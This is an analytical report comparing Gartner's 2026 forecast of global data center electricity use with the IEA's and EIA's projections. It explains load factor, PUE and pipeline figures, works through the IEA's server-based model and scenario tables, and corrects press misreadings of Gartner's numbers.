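# Gartner's 2026 data center electricity forecast compared with IEA and EIA projections

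## What is being measured, and who is measuring it?

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI), use slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. The research company Gartner (2026) forecasts that they will use over 1,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 950 TWh. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s projections cover only the United States.

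The two world figures differ by roughly 250 TWh. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that all US data centers together used less than that in 2025. Two analysts can differ by that much because they expect different growth, count different equipment, or start from different estimates of today's use.

### Inside a data center

Servers, the computers that process data, use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, though the share varies a lot from site to site. Conventional servers run on general-purpose processors. AI servers also have accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many calculations in parallel and draw far more power. Storage systems use about 5% of the electricity, and the switches and routers that connect the machines use up to 5%. Servers, storage and network gear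 together are called IT equipment.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling is the other big use of power. Its share ranges from about 7% in an efficient hyperscale data center (the very large kind that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon operate) to over 30% in a less efficient enterprise data center, which a business or institution runs for its own use. Colocation sites, whose owners rent out space for other companies' machines, fall between the two. The rest of the electricity goes to power supply equipment, including backup batteries, and to lighting and offices.

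Analysts also have to decide what to count as part of a data center. The IEA includes network equipment inside the building but excludes the networks that connect it to users, such as mobile phone towers. Many estimates exclude cryptocurrency mining, although it uses similar buildings and racks of machines.

### Energy, power and the load factor

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity equal to a billion kilowatt-hours, which the EIA writes as BkWh. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use. A one-gigawatt load running all year, for 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 TWh.

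Data centers do not run flat out all year. A server that is waiting for work draws less than its maximum, and cooling needs change with the weather. To get from gigawatts to terawatt-hours one therefore needs the load factor, which is the average power drawn divided by the installed capacity, meaning the power that all the equipment in place could draw at its maximum. Take an invented site with 100 megawatts (MW, a tenth of a gigawatt) of installed capacity and a load factor of 50%:

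100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.5 = 438,000 megawatt-hours, or 438 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

A 100 MW data center with a load factor of 50% uses 0.438 TWh of electricity a year. With a load factor of 80%, the same site would use about 0.701 TWh, so its annual use can't be calculated from its capacity alone.

The error from skipping this step is large. The IEA puts the world's installed data center capacity in 2025 at 114 GW. Multiply that by 8.76 and the answer is about 1,000 TWh, twice the 485 TWh that the agency estimates data centers used that year. Its average load factor for 2025 is 48%. (The IEA's tables call this the capacity factor. Its glossary keeps "load factor" for average demand divided by peak demand, which comes out higher for any site whose peak stays below its installed capacity.)

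Power figures can also measure several different things, and a "100 MW data center" in a news story could refer to any of them. The 114 GW covers IT equipment plus cooling and other auxiliary gear, while the IEA's figure for IT equipment alone is 82 GW. The maximum load with every rack full is usually higher than either number, and the grid connection may be larger still. Operators often ask for more than they need at first and then add servers over time. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* treats this mismatch as a risk for power plant and grid planners.

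### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the use of its IT equipment, so a PUE of 1 would mean that the IT equipment used all the electricity. If the invented site has a PUE of 1.25, about 350 of its 438 GWh go to IT equipment and the other 88 to cooling, power supply and lighting.

The best hyperscale sites reach a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2, according to the IEA, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for older or enterprise sites. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts non-IT electricity use by two-thirds and total use by a quarter. This is hard to do in an existing building because the cooling design and location determine most of the PUE at construction. The IEA estimates that the world average was 1.41 in 2024. That fits the shares given earlier, since a PUE of 1 divided by 0.7, or roughly 1.43, corresponds to IT equipment using about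 70% of the electricity.

If an operator installs more efficient servers and leaves the cooling as it was, total electricity use falls but the PUE gets worse. PUE is therefore a poor measure of how much electricity a site uses or how much useful computing it does. It is useful here for converting between published figures that cover whole facilities and those that cover only the servers, such as the EIA's long-term projections. If servers account for 60% of the total, a whole facility uses about two-thirds more electricity than its servers alone.

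### Forecasts, scenarios and pipelines

Gartner publishes a forecast that gives one number for what it expects in each year covered. Anyone can check those numbers against later estimates.

The IEA and the EIA publish sets of scenarios, called cases, which project what would happen under different assumptions. The IEA has four. Its Base Case is the central projection, and so the natural one to compare with Gartner's number. The Lift-Off Case assumes faster adoption of AI and quicker relief of shortages in chips, electrical equipment and grid connections, while the Headwinds Case assumes slower adoption and more delay. The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for digital services as the Base Case, but with software and hardware that need less electricity to meet it. If the outcome is far from the Headwinds projection, that would show only that the assumed conditions did not occur,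 not that the IEA was wrong.

A pipeline is a list of projects that developers have announced or for which they have requested a grid connection. It is not a forecast or a scenario, and it can grow very fast without any construction. Texas is the clearest example. In December 2024, large electricity users, about three-quarters of them data centers, were waiting to connect 63 GW to the state's main grid. The queue reached 130 GW by April 2025 and over 230 GW by January 2026, according to grid operator data reported by the IEA. The grid's record demand is 85 GW. At a load factor of 50%, 230 GW would use about 1,000 TWh a year, more than the IEA projects for all data centers worldwide in 2030.

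Most of the proposed data center capacity will not exist by 2030. Grid operators in many places now ask applicants for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, to clear out the weaker requests. The IEA concludes that pipelines alone are not a reliable guide to demand, and it discounts them heavily. In the Middle East it counts almost 10 GW of proposed data centers, but its Base Case has only 0.7 GW installed there in 2030. One completed gigawatt-scale site would exceed that figure, so the discount could prove too steep in some places even if it is sensible for the world as a whole.

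### The three organizations

Gartner is a publicly traded American company that sells research and advice, mainly to executives who buy technology and to the companies that supply it. It published its data center forecast in a short press release on June 10, 2026. In the release, Gartner's analyst advises the people who run corporate computing to secure access to the grid and invest in efficient cooling, and the company refers readers to its conferences for more information.

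The IEA is an intergovernmental body in Paris that advises governments on energy supply, demand and policy. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and much of Europe. China and India have the looser status of association countries. The IEA published its first full report on AI and electricity in April 2025 and an update in April 2026. The update comes with a description of the model and tables of capacity, load factor, PUE and consumption, so outsiders can redo much of the arithmetic.

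The EIA is the statistical and analytical agency inside the US Department of Energy. By law, its data and forecasts don't need approval from any other government official, as the EIA (2026) notes in its press releases. Another law requires it to report every year on US energy consumption and supply. The current report, *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (EIA, 2026), runs to 2050 and covers the whole energy system, including data centers. Federal and state governments and industry use it for planning.

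It is tempting to trust the public agencies more because Gartner has something to sell. The best available evidence does not support that shortcut. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, graded the methods of studies published since 2014 and found that the modeling approach was a good predictor of quality, while the main author's affiliation was not. (Their review is not wholly separate from the IEA. A research program under the agency's auspices commissioned it, and both authors later commented on drafts of the IEA's 2026 report.)

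### Why past consumption is also an estimate

Gartner puts data centers' worldwide electricity use in 2025 at 447 TWh, and the IEA puts it at 485 TWh. Both figures are estimates even though the year is over, because nobody adds up utility meter readings for all the world's data centers, and an enterprise server room often shares a meter with the offices around it.

Company reports fill only part of the gap. Kamiya and Coroamă collected energy data from 60 of the largest operators, which by their estimate hold at least three-quarters of the global cloud, colocation and hyperscale market. That leaves out smaller firms and most enterprise sites. Even large companies often report electricity for the whole business. The four biggest operators used over 110 TWh in 2023, and Kamiya and Coroamă had to estimate the share that went to data centers, which they put at about 80%. For Amazon's cloud division,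 the IEA worked out electricity use from figures on water.

Analysts therefore build most of the total from other evidence. They usually start with server shipments, estimate how many servers are still running and how much power each one draws, and multiply by a PUE. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses this method for the United States, and the IEA uses an approach that the same laboratory developed. Shipment figures are fairly reliable, but estimates of how long servers last and how heavily they are used are much less so, and the IEA applies US estimates of both to the rest of the world.

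Even closely related models can give different estimates for past years. The laboratory estimates that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, a figure that the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) repeats for lawmakers. The IEA's estimate for the same country and year is 154 TWh.

Cruder methods do far worse. Some analysts extended an early estimate in line with a proxy such as internet traffic, with an allowance for better efficiency. The studies that Kamiya and Coroamă graded lowest all extrapolated this way, and their estimates of world consumption in 2023 ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh, compared with 210 to 440 TWh for the studies graded highest. Kamiya and Coroamă then checked the latter range by adding up regional studies and, separately, company data, and settled on 300 to 380 TWh, which includes the IEA's figure of 360 TWh for 2023. In *How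 much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton recounts an earlier review, conducted with a co-author, that examined 258 estimates from 46 publications and found only two research groups with credible global models.

If 300 to 380 TWh is about right, the starting point for any projection is uncertain by roughly a tenth in either direction, even before any assumptions about AI.

The United States may soon replace some of this modeling with measurement. The EIA first tried in 2024, when it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but it stopped after two companies sued, as Laila Kearney of Reuters reported. In March 2026 the agency tried again with voluntary pilot surveys. It asked 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, to each report on at least one data center. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), which had pressed for a mandatory survey,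 pointed out that the pilots would reach only a fraction of the country's sites.

On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data center of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would have 1,400 respondents and that public comment closes on January 26, 2027. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), gives 2027 as the first survey year and says the definition covers cooling and backup power as well as IT equipment. The survey would therefore measure whole facilities, while the EIA's long-term projections count servers, so the two sets of numbers could not be compared without conversion.

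## What does Gartner forecast?

Gartner expects the world's data centers to use 565 TWh of electricity in 2026, up 26% from 447 TWh in 2025, and 702 TWh in 2027. For 2030 the company gives only a lower bound, "over 1,200TWh". Its June 2026 release splits the totals for the first three years into conventional servers, AI-optimized servers and everything else:

| | TWh in 2025 | TWh in 2026 | TWh in 2027 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
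|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| AI-optimized servers | 95 | 175 | 258 | 83.6% | 84.2% | 47.8% |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 | 10.5% | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| All data centers | 447 | 565 | 702 | 15.5% | 26.4% | 24.1% |

(The parts for 2027 come to 701 because of rounding.)

The row for AI-optimized servers covers only the electricity used by the machines built for AI work. The electricity that cools them is in the infrastructure row, along with cooling for conventional servers. Gartner doesn't say where it counts storage and network gear. Since the three rows add up to the total, that equipment is probably also in the infrastructure row, under "other infrastructure". If so, dividing the total by the sum of the two server rows would overstate the PUE.

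The release also has a shorter series for "power demand": 104 GW in 2025, 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030.

### Where the growth comes from

Gartner expects data centers' annual electricity use to grow by 118 TWh in 2026. AI-optimized servers account for 80 TWh of that increase, cooling and other infrastructure for 36 TWh, and conventional servers for 2 TWh. For 2027, Gartner forecasts a further increase of 137 TWh, with 83 TWh from AI-optimized servers, 48 TWh from infrastructure and 5 TWh from conventional servers.

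AI's share of the growth is probably larger than that, because new servers need new cooling and almost all the added server load in 2026 is AI. If infrastructure electricity use grows in proportion to server load, AI accounts for about 35 of the 36 TWh of added infrastructure use and roughly 115 of the 118 TWh of total growth. This is an upper estimate, since some of the infrastructure growth could come from storage or from sites unrelated to AI.

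Gartner left 2024 out of the table, but the figures can be calculated from the growth rates. *More Power To You* (Morgan, 2026), published in the trade publication The Next Platform, does this and gets a total of 387 TWh. The same calculation gives about 52 TWh for AI-optimized servers and 191 TWh for conventional servers in 2024. In the forecast, the electricity use of AI-optimized servers therefore grows fivefold from 2024 to 2027, while that of conventional servers grows by less than 5%. Operators may still be buying plenty of conventional servers, if the new ones replace older machines that needed more electricity for the same work.

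### From 702 TWh to over 1,200

Gartner expects data center electricity use to grow from 702 TWh in 2027 to 1,200 TWh in 2030, or 19.6% a year. That is slower than the 26% and 24% it expects for 2026 and 2027, but the annual additions get bigger, averaging 166 TWh. Gartner's release has no figures for 2028 and 2029, but at a constant growth rate, data centers would use about 840 TWh and 1,000 TWh in those years. Morgan calculates growth of 20.8% a year from 2024 to 2030, compared with about 3% for the world's total electricity consumption.

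For data centers to use 1,200 TWh in 2030, the electricity use of AI-optimized servers would have to grow by 30% a year after 2027, well below the growth of 84% in 2026 and 48% in 2027. This assumes that conventional servers' electricity use keeps growing at its 2027 rate of 2.4%, reaching 215 TWh in 2030, and that infrastructure stays at about 35% of the total, as in the table. AI-optimized servers would then use the remaining 565 TWh, as much as Gartner expects all data centers to use in 2026.

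The total is very sensitive to that rate. Under the same assumptions, AI-server growth of 20% a year would bring it to about 1,020 TWh in 2030, not far above the IEA's central projection, while continued growth of 48% would bring it to about 1,600 TWh. Most of the forecast's uncertainty therefore comes from the AI-server row of the table, in years for which Gartner has published no breakdown.

### The 2027 crossover

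Gartner expects AI-optimized servers to overtake conventional servers in electricity use in 2027, at 258 TWh versus 200 TWh. Press reports exaggerated this forecast. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) adds "combined by 2027" in its headline, although the article correctly compares AI-optimized servers with conventional servers.

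The headline is wrong on any reasonable reading of the table. Conventional servers, cooling and other infrastructure together come to 443 TWh in 2027, far more than 258 TWh. Much of the cooling serves AI machines and so arguably isn't "conventional hardware", but even if infrastructure is divided among the kinds of server in proportion to their electricity use, conventional servers and their share come to about 306 TWh.

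AI-optimized servers use 37% of data center electricity in the 2027 forecast and 47% in the 2030 estimate above, which is less than everything else combined in both years.

According to TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins*, "AI-optimized data centers" will pass conventional data centers in 2027, with 258 TWh. Gartner has no such category, and its 258 TWh figure covers only AI-optimized servers. The timing might still be right, since AI would use about 395 TWh in 2027 with a proportional share of infrastructure included, compared with 306 TWh for conventional computing. Gartner's statement that AI-optimized servers will account for 31% of consumption in 2026 also leaves out their share of infrastructure. Including a proportional share would raise AI's part to 47%.

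Gartner forecasts that infrastructure, which includes cooling, will use 195 TWh in 2026. Infrastructure's share of the total falls slightly, from 35.6% in 2025 to 34.5% in 2026. Tom's Hardware also attributes the whole 195 TWh to cooling and describes cooling as a growing share of the total.

### A much higher number than in November

Seven months before the June release, Gartner (2025) forecast that data centers would use 980 TWh in 2030. The new figure is at least 22% higher.

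| | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2025 | 448 TWh | 447 TWh |
| AI-optimized servers in 2025 | 93 TWh | 95 TWh |
| Total in 2030 | 980 TWh | over 1,200 TWh |
| AI-optimized servers in 2030 | 432 TWh (44%) | no figure |
| Average growth, 2025 to 2030 | 17% a year | at least 22% a year |

Gartner's starting point hardly changed, so the revision comes almost entirely from higher expected growth. In November, Gartner expected data centers to add 532 TWh in five years. In June, it expected them to add at least 753 TWh, over 40% more.

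Some of the increase appears to come in 2026 and 2027. At a constant growth rate from 448 to 980 TWh, data centers would use about 520 TWh in 2026 and 610 TWh in 2027, while the June forecast is 565 and 702 TWh. This comparison is rough, because the November forecast may have put more of the growth in the first years. If Gartner did raise its 2026 figure by about 40 TWh, other analysts' estimates for that year will soon give some indication of whether the change was justified.

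Gartner gave no reason for the change, and its June release doesn't mention the November forecast. Its analyst, Linglan Wang, who also spoke for the company in November, attributes the growth to "surging demand for compute-intensive AI workloads". That would explain why consumption rises, but not why Gartner expects so much more of it than before. Technology companies may have raised their spending plans over the winter, or Gartner may have changed its assumptions about how much power AI servers draw. If spending plans grew, other forecasters should take that into account too, whereas a change in assumptions might concern only Gartner.

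The higher numbers may also be older than the release. The Australian version of the release (Gartner, 2026) refers clients to a paid report with "1Q26" in its title, which presumably means the first quarter of 2026. If so, the forecast could be based on information from no later than March.

As of December 5, the June figures still appear to be the latest Gartner has made public, but a newer forecast may be due. Gartner published its November 2025 forecast in the week of its IT infrastructure conference in London, and it promised more on data center power at 2026 conferences in London (November 16–17), Tokyo (December 1–3) and Las Vegas (December 8–10).

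### What "power demand" means

A steady load of 104 GW would use about 911 TWh in a year. Gartner's estimate for 2025 is 447 TWh, which corresponds to an average draw of 51 GW. "Power demand" must therefore mean some kind of maximum, not average draw. It could be installed capacity, the highest load the sites reach, or the power utilities have reserved for them.

The full title of the paid report, *Forecast: Data Centre Power Capacity and Consumption, Worldwide, 2024-2030, 1Q26*, suggests that Gartner's gigawatt figures measure capacity and its terawatt-hour figures measure consumption. The title doesn't specify whether the capacity is for whole facilities or for IT equipment alone. Gartner's 104 GW lies between the IEA's figures of 114 GW for whole facilities and 82 GW for IT equipment.

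Other writers describe the series in different ways. Morgan calls it "power allocation", which sounds more like reserved power than installed equipment. Tom's Hardware describes it as peak capacity that nobody has yet built or connected, but that can't be right for the 2025 figure of 104 GW, because the year was already over.

Gartner's headlines add to the confusion by using "electricity demand" for both terawatt-hours and gigawatts. In the American version of its June release, Gartner forecast that "electricity consumption", measured in terawatt-hours, would grow 26% in 2026. In the Australian version, it forecast that "electricity demand", measured in gigawatts, would grow 27%. In November 2025, however, Gartner had used "electricity demand" in a headline for terawatt-hours, when it announced growth of 16% for that year. Comparing that 16% with the Australian 27% therefore wouldn't show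 how fast growth was speeding up.

### What else is missing

The release doesn't describe the method. Gartner may well explain it to clients in the paid report, but outsiders can't tell whether the forecast starts from server shipments, construction plans or something else, or how long Gartner assumes servers stay in use. They therefore can't grade the forecast by its modeling approach, as Kamiya and Coroamă did with other studies.

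Gartner doesn't give a range. It states the 2027 total to the nearest terawatt-hour, although its figure for 2030 rose by more than 220 TWh between two releases seven months apart. That change is the only public indication of how uncertain the forecast might be, and two releases are too few to judge the uncertainty well.

Gartner also doesn't say whether its totals include cryptocurrency mining. Including it could raise the figures for every year, so they may not be directly comparable with estimates that exclude mining.

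Gartner's regional figures date from November, when it forecast total data center demand of 980 TWh. It expected the United States and China to account for more than two-thirds of data center demand. It also expected data centers' share of electricity consumption to rise between 2025 and 2030 from 4% to 7.8% in the United States and from 2.7% to 5% in Europe, with more moderate growth in China and the rest of Asia. The June release raised the total by 220 TWh but gave no regional breakdown, so the published figures don't show which regions account for the increase.

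Tom's Hardware supplies some of the missing numbers. It puts U.S. data center consumption at 204 TWh in 2026, or 36% of the world total, with about 68 TWh of that in dedicated AI data centers. It also reports that AI-optimized servers will use close to half of all data center electricity in 2030. The article gives no source for these figures, which might come from the paid report. The 2030 share is at least plausible, since it agrees with the 47% estimated above. The U.S. figure is harder to reconcile with the November release. If the United States and China together still account for over two-thirds of the total, a 36% U.S. share would mean China uses more than 30%, or upward of 170 TWh.

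TechRadar and Tom's Hardware report the 36% figure differently. TechRadar gives it as the share of American data center electricity that goes to AI data centers. Tom's Hardware puts that share at one-third and gives 36% as the United States' share of the world total.

### Does the forecast assume enough electricity?

Right after giving the figure of 1,200 TWh, Gartner warns that grid supply "will be insufficient to meet the demands of future data center construction". This warning seems to conflict with the figure, because data centers can't consume electricity they don't get.

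Gartner's forecast most naturally means that data centers will use over 1,200 TWh in 2030, and that developers would like to build even more than the grid can supply. Gartner uses the word "consumption" for 2030 just as it does for 2025. In the same release that forecasts 26% growth for 2026, its analyst says that a lack of power is already holding back AI capacity, so Gartner evidently thinks that a shortage and rapid growth can occur together. Gartner (2024) had already predicted that power availability would constrain 40% of existing AI data centers by 2027.

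Some of the electricity could also come from outside the grid. In November Gartner expected natural gas to be the main power source for data centers in the near term and cleaner on-site sources, such as geothermal plants and small nuclear reactors, to become viable by the end of the decade. An insufficient grid would then slow data centers down without capping their consumption. The June release gives no figure for how much on-site generation the forecast includes.

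But the 1,200 TWh could be what data centers would use if power supply didn't limit them. In that case, Gartner has forecast demand, and actual use will be lower. Tom's Hardware reports that the forecast allows for supply shortages, delayed or canceled projects and the conflict involving Iran, which would count against this interpretation. The release mentions none of these allowances, though, and the article again gives no source.

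Some press coverage went further than the release. Tom's Hardware treats 1,200 TWh as a threshold beyond which the grid can no longer keep up. *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) raises the possibility that growth will stop by 2030. Gartner gives no threshold and doesn't predict a halt, and its figures imply that consumption will grow by about 20% a year up to 2030.

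The comparison with the IEA depends on which interpretation is right. If the 1,200 TWh is electricity that data centers will use, Gartner expects them to use at least 250 TWh more than the IEA does. If it includes demand that the grid can't meet, that demand accounts for some of the gap, but Gartner hasn't said how much.

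## What does the IEA project, and how does its model work?

In its April 2026 report, the IEA projected that data centers will use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030 (rounded to 950 TWh in the text), nearly twice the 485 TWh of 2025. Its current projection, published in November 2026, is roughly 1,000 TWh. The April report is still the better source on the agency's method because it describes the model and breaks the results down by case, region and type of facility.

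### The Base Case

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (TWh) | 416 | 485 | 945 |
| Installed capacity, whole facilities (GW) | 97 | 114 | 226 |
| Installed capacity, IT equipment only (GW) | 68 | 82 | 174 |
| Load factor | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| PUE | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

In this central projection, consumption grows by an average of 14% a year from 2025 to 2030. That is slower than the 17% growth in 2025, but the average yearly increase is larger, at 92 TWh compared with 69 TWh in 2025. IT capacity more than doubles, while the capacity of cooling and other auxiliary equipment grows by about 60%.

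The IEA's tables give figures for 2025 and 2030 but not for the years between. If electricity use grew at a constant rate over that period, data centers would use about 555 TWh in 2026 and 635 TWh in 2027.

The IEA forecasts that the world's total electricity consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centers' share would rise from 1.7% to 2.8%, and they would account for 8% or 9% of the total increase. The United States and China together make up nearly four-fifths of the projected growth in data center consumption. Data center consumption rises from 224 to 426 TWh in the United States and from 117 to 277 TWh in China, but only from 72 to 114 TWh in Europe. Data centers in Africa, the Middle East, and Central and South America together use less than 9 TWh in 2030.

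The IEA expects what it calls AI-focused data centers to use about 465 TWh in 2030, about half of the total. These facilities have many accelerated servers (servers with GPUs or similar chips), and the figure covers the whole facility, including cooling. The IEA estimates that these data centers' electricity use grew by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple from 2025 to 2030.

Those rounded numbers imply that AI-focused data centers used about 155 TWh in 2025, and that all other data centers used about 330 TWh, some 5% more than the year before. Electricity use at the other data centers would have to grow by nearly 8% a year to reach 480 TWh in 2030. The Base Case therefore depends on faster growth at ordinary data centers than in 2025, as well as on growth at AI-focused ones. Some of the growth at ordinary data centers could still come from AI, since they also house accelerated servers.

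The agency's April 2025 report divides the growth by equipment instead. It projects that from 2024 to 2030, electricity use will grow by 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% a year for conventional servers. (Gartner projects only 1% or 2% a year for conventional servers.) Accelerated servers account for almost half of the added electricity, conventional servers and infrastructure for about 20% each, and other IT equipment for about 10%. Those shares and growth rates imply that accelerated servers would use roughly 320 TWh in 2030, not counting their cooling.

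### From server shipments to a stock of machines

The IEA's model calculates electricity use from the number of machines, so it doesn't require an estimate of how many people will use AI or what they will use it for. This is an advantage because a forecast based on queries would multiply the number of queries by the energy per query, and both are very uncertain. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

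The disadvantage is that the result depends on how many servers the industry will buy. The IEA takes its shipment figures from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research company, and checks them against data from the research firms Omdia and SemiAnalysis and from the Borderstep Institute in Germany. It also uses older literature, including 15 Gartner publications from 2014 to 2020. The IEA's view of the past is therefore not fully independent of Gartner's, but those publications are too old to have much influence on a projection about AI.

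IDC's series dates from 2024 and covers 2019 to 2028. The IEA must therefore use another basis for 2029 and 2030, but it doesn't identify it in its description of its method. To avoid relying only on the industry's expectations, the agency also tracks data center projects and considers whether supply constraints will delay deliveries.

The IEA needs to know how long servers last to work out from shipments how many are in use. In a hypothetical example, operators buy a million servers every year and keep each one for five years, so five million are running. If they kept each one for six years, six million would be running, and electricity use would be a fifth higher with no change in shipments.

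The assumed lifetime matters much less for AI servers. If shipments double every year, most of the machines in use are new, and keeping servers for a sixth year adds less than 2% to the stock. An error in the assumed lifetime would therefore mostly affect the figures for conventional servers.

### From machines to electricity

The IEA then estimates each server's average power draw with this equation:

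P = (Pmax − Pidle) × u + Pidle

Pidle is the power a server draws when it isn't doing useful work, Pmax is the most it draws in operation, and u is its utilization rate, from 0 to 1. The power drawn rises linearly with u, from Pidle at 0 to Pmax at 1.

Take an invented AI server with a Pmax of 10 kilowatts (kW), a Pidle of 2 kW and a utilization of 60%:

(10 kW − 2 kW) × 0.6 + 2 kW = 6.8 kW

Raising utilization to 80% would increase the server's average power draw to 8.4 kW. The server would do a third more work for 24% more electricity, because its idle power stays the same.

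The manufacturer's rated power is often higher than Pmax, especially for accelerated servers. If an analyst mistakenly used a 12 kW rating instead of Pmax for the invented server, the average would come out at 8 kW, which is 18% too high. Over millions of servers, this error could be larger than the difference between the IEA's central and highest cases for 2030.

The IEA estimates the number of storage drives from shipments of hard disks and a US estimate of how many drives are solid-state. It estimates network equipment from the number of server ports and assumes that this equipment is always fully used. It estimates the high-speed links between AI servers from the number of accelerated servers alone. Storage and networks together use at most about a tenth of data center electricity, so even large errors in these estimates would have a limited effect on the total.

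Say the invented server's share of storage and network gear draws a steady 0.7 kW. The IT load is then 7.5 kW, or 65.7 megawatt-hours (MWh) over a year. The last step is to multiply by the PUE, which depends on where the server is. With the IEA's average PUEs for 2030, the totals are:

- 72 MWh in a hyperscale data center (PUE 1.10)
- 87 MWh in a colocation data center (PUE 1.33)
- 112 MWh in an enterprise data center (PUE 1.71)

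A million such servers in colocation sites would use 87 TWh a year, close to what the Base Case adds in an average year.

The IEA does this calculation for each region and each type of facility and adds up the results. It starts from the world's stock of equipment and divides it among regions using IDC's regional data, project databases, data center revenues and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. A mistake in the division would distort the figures for individual countries but would affect the world total only through differences in PUE.

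The sum is easy to check by facility type:

| | IT use in 2025 (TWh) | PUE in 2025 | Total in 2025 (TWh) | IT use in 2030 (TWh) | PUE in 2030 | Total in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 177 | 1.13 | 200 | 342 | 1.10 | 378 |
| Colocation and service provider | 114 | 1.49 | 170 | 266 | 1.33 | 355 |
| Enterprise | 61 | 1.89 | 115 | 124 | 1.71 | 213 |
| World | 352 | 1.38 | 485 | 732 | 1.29 | 945 |

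(Small differences come from rounding.)

In the Base Case, enterprise data centers, which businesses run for themselves, use 85% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. This growth is surprising because businesses have spent years moving their computing to the cloud.

The IEA's projection also depends heavily on the fall in PUE. If the world average stayed at its 2025 level, the same IT equipment would bring the total to about 1,010 TWh in 2030, as high as the IEA's Lift-Off Case. More than half of the saving comes from colocation sites, where the average PUE drops from 1.49 to 1.33 in five years. That average fell by 0.07 from 2023 to 2025, so the IEA expects roughly the recent pace to continue. This seems reasonable because so much of the capacity will be new, but the agency bases its rate of improvement on company data from Google, whose sites are not typical.

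The projection is also sensitive to the load factor. Each percentage point changes electricity use in 2030 by about 20 TWh. If AI servers ran closer to full power than existing machines and raised the average from 48% to 55%, the same 226 GW would use about 1,090 TWh.

The IEA's totals probably leave out cryptocurrency mining. The agency's description of its method doesn't mention mining, none of the three facility types is a mining site, and most Bitcoin miners use specialized machines rather than servers.

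### Four cases for 2030

The cases differ by less than one might expect from their names:

| | Hyperscale in 2030 (TWh) | Colocation in 2030 (TWh) | Enterprise in 2030 (TWh) | Total in 2030 (TWh) | Capacity in 2030 (GW) | Total in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 404 | 380 | 225 | 1,008 | 241 | 1,637 |
| Base | 378 | 355 | 213 | 945 | 226 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 390 | 371 | 107 | 868 | 205 | 1,013 |
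| Headwinds | 275 | 303 | 255 | 833 | 200 | 942 |

The Lift-Off Case is only 7% above the Base Case in 2030, even though it also assumes that operators are more flexible about where they build data centers and how they power them. Consumption in the Lift-Off Case grows by an average of 15.8% a year, less than the 16.6% growth in 2025. If growth continued at the 2025 rate, consumption would be slightly above the IEA's highest case.

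In the Headwinds Case, hyperscale sites use 275 TWh, over 100 TWh less than in the Base Case. Enterprise data centers use more electricity than in the Base Case, presumably because fewer companies move their computing elsewhere. A shortage of financing could also slow growth. The IEA notes that data center investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of construction will depend on what investors expect to earn.

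The IEA describes its High Efficiency Case as one with better software, hardware and infrastructure, which is a little misleading. The whole 77 TWh saving comes from enterprise data centers, which use half as much electricity as in the Base Case, while hyperscale and colocation sites use slightly more. Much of the efficiency seems to come from moving work out of companies' own server rooms and into better-run facilities. More than half of the saving is in cooling and other overhead, which is consistent with that explanation.

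The IEA's lowest and highest cases for 2030 differ by 175 TWh, or a bit under 10% either side of the midpoint. That range is too narrow to be a margin of error, and the IEA doesn't present it as one. Kamiya and Coroamă's range for 2023 was proportionally wider, even though that year was already over. All four IEA cases start from 485 TWh in 2025 and have a load factor of 48% in 2030, so they don't show what would happen if either number were wrong.

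By 2035 the scenarios span a range of about 700 TWh. The IEA labels its 2035 numbers "exploratory scenarios" because growth that far ahead is uncertain. Most of the widening comes from the Lift-Off Case, in which consumption keeps growing by 10% a year after 2030, compared with 5% in the Base Case.

Elsewhere in the same report, the IEA gives the 2035 range as 700 to 1,700 TWh, but the range in the data tables is 942 to 1,637 TWh. The first range is probably left over from the IEA's 2025 report, which had the same values.

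### What changed from 2025 to 2026

The IEA barely touched its central projection between the two April reports, but it moved the other cases a good deal:

| | April 2025 report | April 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Use in 2024 | 415 TWh | 416 TWh |
| Base Case in 2030 | 945 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Lift-Off Case in 2030 | about triple the 2024 level | 1,008 TWh |
| Lift-Off Case in 2035 | over 1,700 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
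| High Efficiency Case in 2035 | about 970 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds Case in 2035 | about 700 TWh | 942 TWh |

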